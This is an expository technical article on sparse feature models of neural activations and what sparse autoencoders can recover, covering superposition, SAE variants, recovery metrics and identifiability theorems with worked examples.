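# Sparse feature models of neural activations and what sparse autoencoders can recover

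## The model and the autoencoder

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers. This list is the layer's activation vector, x, and its length is the layer's dimension, d. In a language model, each layer produces one such vector for every word or word fragment, and d is typically several hundred to several thousand. Looking at the entries (the "neurons") one at a time mostly fails to show what a network represents. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, noted that neurons with one clear meaning occur in image networks but seem rare in large language models, where a neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

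The sparse feature model, a common explanation of neural activations, treats each activation vector as a sum of a few components, called features, drawn from a very large set. One feature might stand for French text, another for an open quotation mark. In the simplest version, each feature has its own direction in the d-dimensional space, and there are more features than dimensions. A neuron's value is the vector's coordinate along one axis, so many features contribute to it.

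If the sparse feature model is roughly right, the features exist and researchers can look for them. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with one hidden layer. They train it to rebuild activation vectors from a few active hidden units, called latents. They hope that the latents match the features, but the training procedure doesn't check whether they do.

### Where the idea comes from

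SAEs build directly on earlier work known as sparse coding or dictionary learning, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field wrote each small patch of a natural photograph as a sum of a few elements from a shared set, which they learned from the photographs. These elements were short oriented edges, much like the patterns that excite cells in the visual cortex.

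Two decades later Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, took sparse coding to language. They worked with word embeddings, which assign each word a single vector. The vector of an ambiguous word such as *tie* turned out to be approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have, with common senses weighing more. To test this, they merged pairs of unrelated words into artificial ambiguous words, retrained, and compared the new vectors with the predicted sums. With ten merged pairs the cosine similarity was about 0.9. (Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors: 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle.)

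They also could not identify the senses of *tie* from its vector alone, because a vector can be written as a sum of others in infinitely many ways. This problem persists today. They addressed it by requiring all words to draw on the same set of directions, with each word using only a few. For 300-dimensional embeddings, they chose about 2,000 directions and at most five per word.

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues applied this picture to the hidden layers of neural networks and showed that small networks trained on artificial data store more features than they have dimensions, provided the features are sparse. Researchers first tested SAEs on artificial activations soon after. In 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues reported interpretable latents from language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and a second group did so for a one-layer transformer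 with 512 neurons. SAEs then grew quickly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an SAE with 34 million latents for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million were ever active.

So far, a feature has been a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found cases such as the days of the week laid out in a circle, and proposed a broader definition in which a feature can fill a plane or a larger subspace.

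### The generative model

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, write the general model compactly. With a noise term added, it is

x = S_1 f_1 + S_2 f_2 + … + S_M f_M + ξ

M is the number of features. S_i is a d × d_i matrix whose columns span feature i's subspace. The vector f_i has d_i coordinates, which give the feature's position in that subspace on a particular input. The feature is inactive when f_i is zero. Its frequency is p_i = Pr[f_i ≠ 0], which the model assumes is much smaller than 1. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) also includes a noise term ξ for whatever the features don't account for.

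The number of features active on one input, K, is on average the sum of all the p_i. If 10,000 features are each active on one input in 500, K is about 20.

The usual one-direction model is the case where every d_i equals 1. S_i then shrinks to a single column, a unit vector w_i, and f_i becomes an ordinary number:

x = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + … + f_M w_M + ξ

The model is linear only in its last step, which maps the feature values to the activation vector by a weighted sum. As Elhage and colleagues stress, the feature values f_i can depend on the text in an arbitrarily complicated way.

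If d_i can exceed 1, any two one-dimensional features could count as one two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues rule this out by requiring features to be irreducible. A feature is reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude could be an example of the first case, and dog breed, stored with one axis per breed, is an example of the second.

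None of this defines what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and leaned towards the third, that a feature is a property of the input that would reliably have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. They admitted that this is slightly circular. Artificial data avoids the problem because the experimenter builds the features into it. For a real network, "true feature" can only mean whatever components make the equation hold, if any do.

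The equation also leaves a lot unspecified. Very different sets of activations can satisfy it, so anyone generating artificial activations has to make many further choices. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark for SAEs, specifies everything the equation leaves open and sets d_i = 1 throughout.

| What must be fixed | Value chosen by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso |
|---|---|
| Dimension d | 768 |
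| Number of features M | 16,384 |
| Frequencies p_i | from 0.4 down to 0.0005, falling off roughly as word frequencies do |
| Active features per input K | 34 on average |
| Size of f_i when active | feature averages between 4 and 5, with random spread |
| Angles between directions | a feature's largest cosine similarity with any other averages about 0.15 |
| Correlations | a weak random pattern of features that tend to be active together |
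| Hierarchy | 128 trees covering 10,880 features; a "child" is active only if its "parent" is |

Nobody knows these numbers for a real network. Researchers often assume, as Michaud and colleagues do, that the frequencies follow a power law. If the features are ranked from most to least common, this means p_i is proportional to i^−(1+α). With a larger frequency exponent α, frequency drops more steeply from common features to rare ones.

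The parameters also interact. Dalili and Mahdavi cap the cosine similarity between any two feature subspaces at a small number μ, and their recovery guarantee assumes that K is below ½(1 + 1/μ). This allows five active features at μ = 0.1 and three at μ = 0.15, while the benchmark averages 34. Such conditions are set for the worst case, so features may still be recoverable from data that violate them, but the guarantee no longer applies.

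### Superposition, with three features in two dimensions

A d-dimensional space has room for only d directions at right angles to each other. If M is larger than d, some directions must overlap, and this is superposition. The room grows enormously once small overlaps are acceptable: the number of almost-perpendicular directions that fit into a space rises exponentially with its dimension. The price is interference. Measuring x along w_i, by taking the dot product of the two, gives

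w_i · x = f_i + (the other active features, each multiplied by the cosine between its direction and w_i)

plus any noise.

Shi and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which overlapping directions count as superposition only if some decoding procedure can also recover each feature's value to within a chosen tolerance. They also distinguish superposition from a case that looks similar. If two features at right angles are both rotated by 45 degrees, each of the two neurons responds to both features, but the features' directions still do not overlap.

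One of their examples has three unit directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart: w_1 = (1, 0), w_2 = (−0.5, 0.87) and w_3 = (−0.5, −0.87). Each pair has a cosine of −0.5. The features are nonnegative and there is no noise. To read the features back, we project x onto each direction and set negative results to zero.

| True values (f_1, f_2, f_3) | Activation vector x | Measured along w_1, w_2, w_3 | Negatives set to zero |
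|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, −1, −1) | (2, 0, 0) |
| (2, 1, 0) | (1.5, 0.87) | (1.5, 0, −1.5) | (1.5, 0, 0) |
| (3, 2, 1) | (1.5, 0.87) | (1.5, 0, −1.5) | (1.5, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

With one active feature, the simple readout is exact because the interference is negative and the threshold removes it. With two, it gives zero for feature 2 and too small a value for feature 1. The second and third rows have the same activation vector x, so no method can tell them apart from x alone. A preference for few active features selects (2, 1, 0), the sparsest explanation without negative values. The simple readout therefore gets the second row wrong even though x and this preference are enough to recover it.

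How much this matters depends on how often the features are active. If each is active independently on 1% of inputs, two or more are active together on about 3 inputs in 10,000, or roughly 1% of the inputs with any active feature. If each is active on 30% of inputs, that share rises to a third.

The threshold matters just as much. In an even smaller case from the same survey, two features with frequency p share a single dimension and point in opposite directions. The best linear readout explains half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A readout that also sets negative values to zero explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p), which is 99% for p = 0.01.

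### The sparse autoencoder

In those examples the directions were given. An SAE must estimate the directions and the feature values together, and all it has to go on is a large collection of activation vectors. It consists of an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

The encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a thresholding function σ, which sets most results to zero. (The commonest is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero.) The output z holds one activation for each of the m latents. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a sum of its columns, one direction per latent, each multiplied by that latent's activation. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to lower the loss

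‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (a measure of how much of z is active)

averaged over the activation vectors. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and the number λ sets its weight. Designers usually hold the decoder columns at length 1, since otherwise the SAE could shrink z and lengthen the columns to escape the penalty. The network under study stays as it is.

Ideally, each w_i has a column of W_d that lies along it, and the matching entry of z tracks f_i. The researcher chooses the width m without knowing M, so an SAE with 34 million latents does not show that a network has 34 million features.

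Classical sparse coding searches for the best coefficients separately for every input. The SAE encoder replaces that search with one matrix multiplication and a threshold, which makes it fast enough to run on billions of vectors. Shi and colleagues report a second argument for the simple encoder: if only an elaborate search could extract a feature, the network's later layers might not be able to use it either. This argument is plausible but has not yet been tested empirically.

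The main versions of the SAE differ in how they keep z sparse.

- L1 SAEs add the sum of all latent activations to the loss, multiplied by λ.
- TopK SAEs have no penalty; on each input they keep the k largest latents and set the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK SAEs, introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), keep the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs, so that a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one.
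- JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent and penalise the number of active latents directly.
- Matryoshka SAEs, from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), typically select latents as BatchTopK does, but the first few latents must also reconstruct the input on their own, as must the first few hundred, and so on up to the full width.

The L1 penalty grows with the size of an activation, so the SAE can lower its loss by making activations too small. For a feature with true value 1 and λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest at 0.9. The other rules avoid this but rely on assumptions of their own. TopK, for instance, suits data in which every input contains about the same number of features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, therefore warns against ranking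 these rules by reconstruction alone.

### What counts as recovery

"The SAE found the feature" can mean several things. Dalili and Mahdavi separate the problem of identifying which features are active on an input, which the encoder addresses, from the problem of identifying the subspaces in which features lie, which the decoder addresses. An SAE can do well on one problem and badly on the other.

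Direction recovery means that some latent's decoder direction lies close to w_i. Activation recovery means that some latent is active on nearly the same inputs as feature i. A feature with d_i above 1 has no single correct direction, so the fitting notion is subspace recovery, which means that the decoder directions of a group of latents together span a subspace close to S_i. Someone still has to work out which latents form the group.

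The most common score for directions is matched cosine similarity (MCC). It pairs latents with true features one to one to maximize total similarity, then averages the absolute cosine similarity over the pairs. A looser variant uses the best latent for each true feature, so two features can share a latent. Both scores are averages, so a middling value could mean that some features were recovered perfectly and others missed, or that all were recovered imprecisely. Many authors therefore also report the share of features recovered, which is the fraction of true features whose cosine similarity with at least one latent exceeds a cut-off, often 0.9.

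The matched score can be misleading when the SAE is narrow, because the number of pairs it averages is the smaller of m and M. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend 4,096 latents for their 16,384 features, so even a perfect score of 1 would leave three quarters of the features without a latent.

The usual score for activations is F1. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 10,000 inputs, and a latent is active on 80 inputs, including 60 of those 100. The latent's precision is 60/80 = 0.75 and its recall is 60/100 = 0.6. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here equals 0.67. Accuracy would be useless because a latent that was never active would be right on 99% of the inputs.

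Two other metrics, explained variance and L0, can be computed without knowing the true features. Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared reconstruction error to the total variance of the activations, so perfect reconstruction gives 1. L0 is the average number of active latents per input. On artificial data, it can be compared with K.

### Why good reconstruction is not enough

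In the earlier example of three feature directions in the plane, an SAE with four latents pointing right, left, up and down can rebuild every point exactly using at most two latents, so its explained variance is 1. But only feature 1 has a latent along its direction. The latents nearest to features 2 and 3 are 30 degrees off, with a cosine similarity of 0.87, so at a cut-off of 0.9 the SAE recovers one of the three features.

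This wrong dictionary can even reconstruct an input more accurately than the right one. It reconstructs the input with true values (2, 1, 0) exactly, using 1.5 of "right" and 0.87 of "up". The true directions with the simple threshold readout return only (1.5, 0, 0) and leave a squared error of 0.75. A TopK SAE with k = 2 would not reduce its error by moving from the four axes to the true directions.

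Sparsity can favour the true directions, but not on every input. When feature 2 is active alone with value 1, the axes need two latents with activations that sum to 1.37, while the true direction needs one latent at 1, so both an L1 penalty and a TopK limit of k = 1 favour the true direction. On the input (2, 1, 0), the L1 penalty favours the axes, whose activations sum to 2.37, compared with 3 for the true directions. Which dictionary sparsity favours overall depends on how often features are active together, and so on the p_i.

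The same toy case shows that a latent can recover when a feature is active without recovering its direction. If only one feature is ever active at a time, the "up" latent is active exactly when feature 2 is, so its F1 is 1 even though it points in the wrong direction.

In high dimensions, an SAE can also miss a great many rare features and lose almost no explained variance, because squared error weights a feature by how often it occurs. Missing a feature active on one input in 10,000 adds about a thousandth as much error as missing an equally large one active on one input in ten. The gap between reconstruction and recovery is not confined to constructed cases. In tests by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, Matryoshka SAEs recovered the planted features best despite reconstructing poorly. Such a mismatch is easy to see on artificial data. On a language model, where nobody has the list of true features,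 researchers can compute explained variance and L0 but none of the recovery scores.

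## Mathematical results: when the features are determined by the data

An SAE can find the true features only if the activation vectors distinguish them from every rival set, such as the four axes in the earlier plane example. The first question is therefore whether any method could find the features, even with unlimited data and computing time.

Two older fields supply most of the answers. Compressed sensing takes the directions as known and asks for the feature values, while dictionary learning asks for both. The basic results assume one-dimensional features and no noise, so the model is

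x = W f

The columns of W are the M feature directions w_1, …, w_M, and f lists the M feature values. The list f is K-sparse, meaning that at most K of its values are nonzero.

### When the directions are known

Suppose we know W and x and want to find f such that x = Wf. With more features than dimensions, infinitely many f solve this equation, but requiring f to be sparse can leave only one. Let f and f′ be two K-sparse vectors that give the same x. Then W(f − f′) = 0, and f − f′ has at most 2K nonzero entries. If the only 2K-sparse vector that W sends to zero is the zero vector, then f = f′.

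If feature values can be negative, the converse also holds. Any nonzero 2K-sparse vector v with Wv = 0 is the sum of two K-sparse vectors a and b, so a and −b give the same x.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, define the spark condition as the requirement that any 2K of the directions are linearly independent, so that none of those 2K is a weighted sum of the others. A d-dimensional space holds at most d linearly independent vectors, so K can be at most d/2 in a layer with superposition.

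Any two of the three directions at 120 degrees are independent, so codes with one active feature are unique. But w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 0, so the spark condition fails for K = 2. For example, the codes (2, 1, 0), (1, 0, −1) and (0, −1, −2) all give the same x. Only the first has no negative values, so requiring nonnegative values can restore uniqueness where the condition fails.

Checking every group of 2K directions is hopeless when M is large. A cheaper test looks only at pairs. The mutual coherence μ, as Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2016) define it in *On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery*, is the largest absolute cosine between two different directions. Low coherence guarantees unique codes, by a short argument. Suppose Wv = 0 for some nonzero 2K-sparse v, and let v_i be its largest entry in absolute value. The dot product of Wv with w_i is zero, so the other entries must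 cancel v_i:

|v_i| ≤ (2K − 1) · μ · |v_i|

This is impossible if (2K − 1)μ < 1, which rearranges to K < ½(1 + 1/μ). Dalili and Mahdavi assume the same bound for their subspaces.

When M is much larger than d, some pair of directions must have a cosine of at least about 1/√d, so the coherence guarantee covers at most about √d active features, as Shi and colleagues explain. For 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the lowest possible coherence is about 0.035. Even with the best arrangement, the guarantee then covers only 14 active features, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use 34 on average. The argument is too pessimistic because it assumes that every overlap has the maximum size and that they all add up. In most arrangements the overlaps are smaller and partly cancel.

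The restricted isometry property deals with whole groups of directions instead of pairs. W has this property at level δ, a number below 1, if every 2K-sparse vector v satisfies

(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Wv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

In words, W roughly preserves the length of sparse vectors. The left-hand inequality rules out Wv = 0 for nonzero v, so K-sparse codes are unique. It also limits the effect of noise. If two K-sparse codes give activation vectors a distance ε apart, the codes themselves are at most ε/√(1 − δ) apart.

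Random directions have the property with high probability once

d ≥ C · K · log(M/K)

for some constant C. The number of features enters only through a logarithm, so extra features are cheap. With K = 34 and M = 16,384, K log(M/K) is about 210. Raising M to a million raises it only to about 350. These figures give the scale and not a threshold, since C need not be 1. A network's directions also come from training, and nothing guarantees that they behave like random ones.

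### When the directions are unknown

When W is also unknown, we can always renumber the features, or double the length of w_i and halve f_i, and fit the data equally well. If directions must have length 1 and values must be nonnegative, we can no longer rescale the features, but we can still renumber them. The features are identifiable if the data determine everything except the numbering.

When features are sparse, the geometry of the data can reveal their directions. Suppose three features have linearly independent directions in three-dimensional space, and two features are active on each input. Every activation vector then lies on one of three planes through the origin, each containing two of the directions. Any two planes share one feature, so they intersect in a line along that feature's direction. With enough points, we can find the planes and intersect them to recover the directions.

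Hillar and Sommer proved a general version. If W meets the spark condition and the data contain enough suitable activation vectors for every possible set of K active features, then any set of M directions that reproduces the data exactly with K-sparse codes must be the true set, up to order and scale. Earlier work also required that set of M directions to meet the spark condition, but this theorem does not.

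The proof first uses a counting argument. Another dictionary that fits the data has only finitely many sets of K directions. If the data contain many vectors with the same K active features, enough of those vectors must also share a set of K directions in the other dictionary to make the two K-dimensional spans coincide. A combinatorial lemma then shows that the individual directions must match too.

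Drawing K + 1 random vectors for each set of K features is enough to determine the features with probability one. For M = 50 features and K = 3, there are 19,600 sets, so 78,400 vectors suffice. For M = 16,384 and K = 34, the same formula gives more than 10^100 vectors. Far fewer may be enough, but the theorem can't be applied directly to a language model's activations when it requires this many.

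Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, prove a weaker result that needs far less data. In their main result M equals d, so there is no superposition. Each feature is active independently with a fixed probability and takes a Gaussian value when active, so some inputs have many active features. They look for the dictionary that reproduces the data exactly with the smallest sum of absolute feature values. If the directions overlap little enough, the true dictionary is a local minimum of this sum with high probability, given about C · M log M activation vectors. For M = 768, M log M is about 5,100.

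A local minimum is a dictionary that no small change improves, but a very different dictionary could still score better. In the paper's simulations with two directions in a plane, wrong minima were rare as long as the features were sparse or the directions were distinct. The paper gave no proof of this for higher dimensions.

### When the number of features is also unknown

Both theorems take M as given. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) also compares the true dictionary with alternatives of other sizes.

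These results assume that on every input, the activation vector equals W f exactly, where f is nonnegative and K-sparse and the directions (the columns of W) have length 1. For some fixed γ > 0, W must satisfy ‖Wv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every 2K-sparse v, which is the lower half of the restricted isometry property. A rival dictionary has m directions, uses at most k of them on any input, and must meet the same condition with k in place of K.

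The theorem also requires the feature values to be "K-rich". This means that for any K features, the values they take on inputs where no other feature is active must not all fit into finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces of the K-dimensional space of possible values. For K = 2, the pairs (f_1, f_2) must not all lie on finitely many lines through the origin, as they would if feature 2 always had twice the value of feature 1.

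This is a strong requirement, because every combination of K features has to occur, however odd. No finite sample is rich, since finitely many pairs always fit on finitely many lines. The theorem is therefore about all the inputs a network could receive rather than a training set.

Under these assumptions, Theorem 1 gives three conclusions about rivals that reproduce every activation vector exactly:

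- No rival has k below K, whatever its width.
- A rival with m = M and k = K is the true dictionary, up to the order of the features.
- A rival with m below M has k of at least 2K.

With M = 16,384 and K = 34, removing a single direction would force the dictionary to use at least 68 directions on some input, although the average number of active directions might hardly change. The theorem also does not rule out different dictionaries that are wider than the true one.

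The proof matches the true directions with the rival ones. Every activation vector built from a given set of K true features lies in the span of at most k rival directions. There are only finitely many sets of k rival directions, so by richness the span of a single set must contain the K-dimensional span of the true features, which requires k ≥ K. If k = K and m = M, the two spans are equal, and intersecting the spans for different sets of features gives the individual directions, as with the three planes.

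The case m < M is harder. Each true direction is a weighted sum of at most k rival directions, which we call its partners. Suppose k < 2K. Any group of up to 2K true directions is linearly independent, so it has at least as many partners as members. Any group of up to K true directions lies in the span of one set of k rival directions, so it has at most k ≤ 2K − 1 partners.

Peng and colleagues show that every group of true directions then has at least as many partners as members. Suppose some group has fewer, and take a smallest such group. It has more than 2K members. We can join 2K + 1 of them into a tree with 2K links, where each link stands for a different partner shared by the two members it joins. If we colour the tree's members alternately red and blue, one colour has at most K members. Each of the 2K links touches one of them, so they have at least 2K partners, which contradicts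 the limit of 2K − 1. By Hall's theorem on matchings, every true direction can therefore have a partner of its own. This gives m ≥ M, so a rival with m < M must have k ≥ 2K.

For almost every choice of true directions, the cost rises as the rival shrinks further:

k ≥ 1 + (d − 1)(M − m)/M

This result comes from counting free parameters. A unit vector in d dimensions has d − 1 of them, so the M true directions have M(d − 1) in total. The rival dictionary has m(d − 1) for its own directions and at most M(k − 1) for the weighted sums that produce the true ones. If the rival's total is less than M(d − 1), it can reproduce almost no set of true directions. In 768 dimensions, an exact dictionary with a quarter fewer directions than the true one therefore needs at least 193 active directions on some input, for almost every set of true directions.

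None of this shows that a network has such features. The paper itself notes that a conclusion this strong could be a reason to doubt the postulate.

### Where uniqueness fails

Features that always occur together break the richness condition. Suppose features i and j are active on exactly the same inputs. If their values keep a fixed ratio, f_j = c f_i, their joint contribution is f_i(w_i + c w_j). One direction then does the work of two, and a preference for few active features selects the merged direction. If the values vary freely, we need two directions, but the data do not settle which two:

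f_i w_i + f_j w_j = f_i (w_i − t w_j) + (f_j + t f_i) w_j

This holds for every t ≥ 0. The new values are nonnegative and active on the same inputs as the old ones, so we cannot use sparsity to choose between them.

Hierarchy causes a similar problem. Let feature i stand for sport and feature j for tennis, with the child j active only when its parent i is. For every λ ≥ 0,

f_i w_i + f_j w_j = (f_i + λ f_j) w_i + f_j (w_j − λ w_i)

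The right-hand side replaces the child's direction w_j by w_j − λ w_i and raises the parent's value to compensate. The parent's new value is positive exactly when the old one was, because the child is never active alone. Both features are therefore active on the same inputs as before, so the number of active features is unchanged. Peng and colleagues note that the data can still determine when each feature is active, though not the child's direction.

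The error in direction can be large. If w_i and w_j are at right angles, the cosine similarity between the old and new child directions is 1/√(1 + λ²), which falls below 0.9 once λ exceeds 0.48. A dictionary could then correctly identify every input on which tennis is active and still fail the usual test of direction recovery.

λ can also be negative, as long as the parent's new value never drops below zero. If both features equal 1 whenever the child is active, then setting λ = −1 makes the parent's value zero on those inputs and changes the child's direction to w_i + w_j. This is feature absorption. Sparsity favours the wrong answer here because one active feature replaces two.

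An L1 penalty has the same bias. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) proved that if a child feature never occurs without its parent, the two cannot both be present at an optimum of the L1 objective unless their directions coincide. Dorrell found no violation of the underlying condition among 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE trained on the language model GPT-2 small. The absence of such parent-child pairs from a trained SAE is therefore not evidence that the network lacks hierarchical features.

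A feature with more than one dimension leaves its axes open. For any invertible d_i × d_i matrix R,

S_i f_i = (S_i R)(R⁻¹ f_i)

S_i R has the same column space as S_i, and R⁻¹ f_i is zero exactly when f_i is. If the days of the week lie on a circle, for instance, we can rotate the two axes of its plane by any angle without changing any activation vector. Sparsity could single out one pair of axes if the two coordinates were never active together, but the feature would then be reducible to two separate ones under Engels and colleagues' definition.

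The subspace itself can still be identifiable. Suppose that all features have the same dimension, that the subspaces of any 2K of them are linearly independent, and that every combination of K features occurs with sufficiently varied values. Then the intersection argument works as before, because if two sets of K features share only feature i, their spans intersect in exactly the subspace of feature i. This argument applies only to alternative models whose features have that same dimension. An ordinary SAE has one direction per latent and could cover the subspace in other ways.

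### Whether learned dictionaries meet the conditions

For a real network, researchers can test these conditions only on the directions an SAE has learned. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) did so in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, where they call an SAE identifiable if two training runs on unlimited data would give nearly the same directions and activations. Such agreement does not prove that the latents are the true features, but disagreement means that at least one run failed to recover them.

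Two encoders can share a dictionary and reconstruct every point equally well, but still use different features to represent the same point. This can happen when the dictionary contains two different pairs of axes for the same plane, and one encoder uses the first pair while the other uses the second. Nelson and colleagues base their impossibility theorem on an example of this kind.

The restricted isometry property excludes such dictionaries, but checking it for every group of latents is infeasible. Nelson and colleagues note, citing a 2012 paper by Spielman, Wang and Wright, that the task is no easier when the dictionary is unknown. They therefore require the property only for groups consisting of the latents active on either of two observed inputs. If two SAEs both satisfy this weaker condition and reconstruct nearly every activation vector with a small enough error, their directions and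 activations agree closely, up to order and sign, and any remaining difference shrinks to zero as the error does.

The theorem also assumes varied data. For each latent, there must be two inputs that share that active latent and no others. A child latent that never occurs without its parent violates this assumption. The latents' values must also vary enough. When Nelson and colleagues formalised the proof in the proof-checking language Lean, they found that their original version of this last assumption was too weak and replaced it.

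They then measured how strongly latents relevant to the same input overlap. The main test used Pythia-160M, a small language model with 768-dimensional activations, and SAEs with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active per input. For each input, they took the 80 latents with the strongest response. The score is the sum of a latent's squared cosine similarities with the other 79, averaged over the 80 latents. Perpendicular directions would score 0, and random ones about 79/768, or 0.10. TopK SAEs scored 0.18 on Pythia and 0.16 on the image model DINOv2. Latents that respond to the same input overlap more than random directions would, but not drastically more.

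An average of this kind cannot show that the theorem's condition holds, because the condition depends on the worst group. Two identical directions among the 80 would add only 0.025 to the score, but they would make the codes ambiguous. The theorem also covers only reconstruction errors close to zero, and on Pythia the error was between 15% and 18% of the squared length of the activation vectors.

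Nelson and colleagues also trained SAEs with a penalty on the overlap, starting from a TopK variant that allows negative activations. The penalty reduced the score from 0.18 to 0.11 on Pythia and from 0.16 to 0.13 on DINOv2. They measured agreement between runs as the number of latents active in both, divided by the number active in at least one. With the penalty, agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.59 on DINOv2 but fell from 0.63 to 0.53 on Pythia.

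## Mathematical results: what the best-fitting autoencoder learns

An SAE may not find the true features even when the data determine them, because training minimizes a loss that does not include those features. An SAE that reached the lowest possible loss would mostly learn the true dictionary if features occur one at a time, but it often would not if some features depend on others, and better training would not help.

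### A tied autoencoder without a sparsity penalty

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analysed a stripped-down SAE. It has no biases and no sparsity penalty, and its encoder and decoder share one set of weights ("tied weights"). If the columns of V are the latent directions, then

z = σ(Vᵀx), x̂ = Vz

where σ sets negative numbers to zero. The loss is the average of ‖x − x̂‖². The SAE has at least as many latents as there are features. The features are nonnegative, independent and equally frequent, and no two feature directions have a positive cosine. That last assumption keeps interference from ever being positive, so the threshold can remove it.

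The first theorem covers directions that fall into groups at right angles to one another. A group can be a single direction, two opposite directions, or a larger set in which every pair has the same negative cosine, such as three directions at 120 degrees. For such directions, V = W with any spare latents set to zero is a minimum of the loss, however often the features are active. The learned code is z = σ(Wᵀx), the simple readout from the earlier three-feature example.

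This is right for single directions and opposite pairs, because the readout rebuilds every activation vector exactly. It fails for three directions at 120 degrees once the SAE has a fourth latent, because four latents along the axes then rebuild every point exactly, as in the earlier example, and the true directions do not. The proof shows only that the reconstruction errors average to zero, which does not make the squared error minimal. The paper's two worked examples therefore show what this encoder does when given the true directions, but training would not always produce those directions.

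### Lost information and a failing encoder

Both examples have three features in two dimensions. In the first, the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). In the second, they are (0, 1), (0.87, −0.5) and (−0.87, −0.5), which are 120 degrees apart.

| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| True values | (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) | (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) |
| Activation vector x | (0.5, 0.2) | (0.17, 0.3) |
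| Sparsest exact code | (0.5, 0.2, 0) | (0.4, 0.2, 0) |
| Code the SAE returns | (0.5, 0.2, 0) | (0.3, 0, 0) |
| Squared reconstruction error | 0 | 0.03 |

Cui and colleagues call the first result feature shrinking. Feature 2 was the strongest of the three, but after encoding it looks weaker than feature 1. Features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions and mostly cancel, so the original code (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) produces the same activation vector x as (0.5, 0.2 + t, t) for every t ≥ 0. The SAE returned the sparsest of these codes, (0.5, 0.2, 0). This is hardly a flaw in the SAE, because no method can determine from x which code produced it, and neither can the network's later layers.

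The second example, which the paper calls feature vanishing, combines two failures, as the input (3, 2, 1) did in the earlier table. The change from (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.2, 0) is due to lost information, since both codes give the same x. The encoder is responsible for the further change to (0.3, 0, 0), because a search for the sparsest code would have returned (0.4, 0.2, 0). The reconstruction loses a quarter of the squared length of x.

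Only the encoder's failure is a limit of SAEs themselves. The paper treats the two failures as one when it concludes that SAEs generally fail to recover the features.

### Features that occur one at a time

Neither failure can happen when only one feature is active, because the simple readout is then exact. Cui and colleagues use this to prove a theorem about rare features. If each of M features is active with probability p and Mp is small, the fraction of inputs with one active feature is about Mp, and the fraction with two or more is about (Mp)²/2. As p goes to zero, the single-feature inputs dominate the loss. The true dictionary reconstructs them perfectly, so it is a minimum.

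The theorem is useful only when Mp, or K, is small, and a small p is not enough to ensure this. In the earlier case of 10,000 features with K = 20, every feature is rare, but K is too large for the theorem to be of much use.

The assumption that no two feature directions have a positive cosine is also restrictive. Dorrell points out that at most 2d such directions fit into d dimensions, so a 768-dimensional layer could hold no more than 1,536 such features. In Cui and colleagues' simulation, 200 features share 20 dimensions, where at most 40 could satisfy the assumption. The SAE's latents still responded to fewer true features each as the features became rarer, so the trend seems to hold even where the proof does not apply. One reason may be that positive cosines don't matter if the SAE keeps only its largest latent, because when only one feature is active, its own direction always gives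 the largest reading.

A third theorem, which states that with exactly M latents the true dictionary is the only minimum in this limit, is false. One counterexample has four features that point right, left, up and down in a plane, and four latents that point along the diagonals. When the "right" feature has value 1, two diagonal latents are active at 0.71 each and together reconstruct it exactly. The latents can reconstruct every point in the plane in the same way, so the loss is zero even though each latent is 45 degrees from the nearest feature. The paper's proof covers only the case of two perpendicular features.

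In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion for SAEs with separate encoder and decoder weights. They replaced the loss with a sum over features, where each term is the loss when only that feature is active. This simplified loss is zero whenever the SAE maps every w_i to itself, which many weight settings do. In one of their experiments with four features, the loss fell almost to zero, but none of the learned directions matched a feature. For equally frequent features, their bound on the difference between the simplified and real losses is CK², where C is the largest squared error on any input. This bound is informative only when K is well below 1, so the analysis covers about the same range as Cui and colleagues' theorem.

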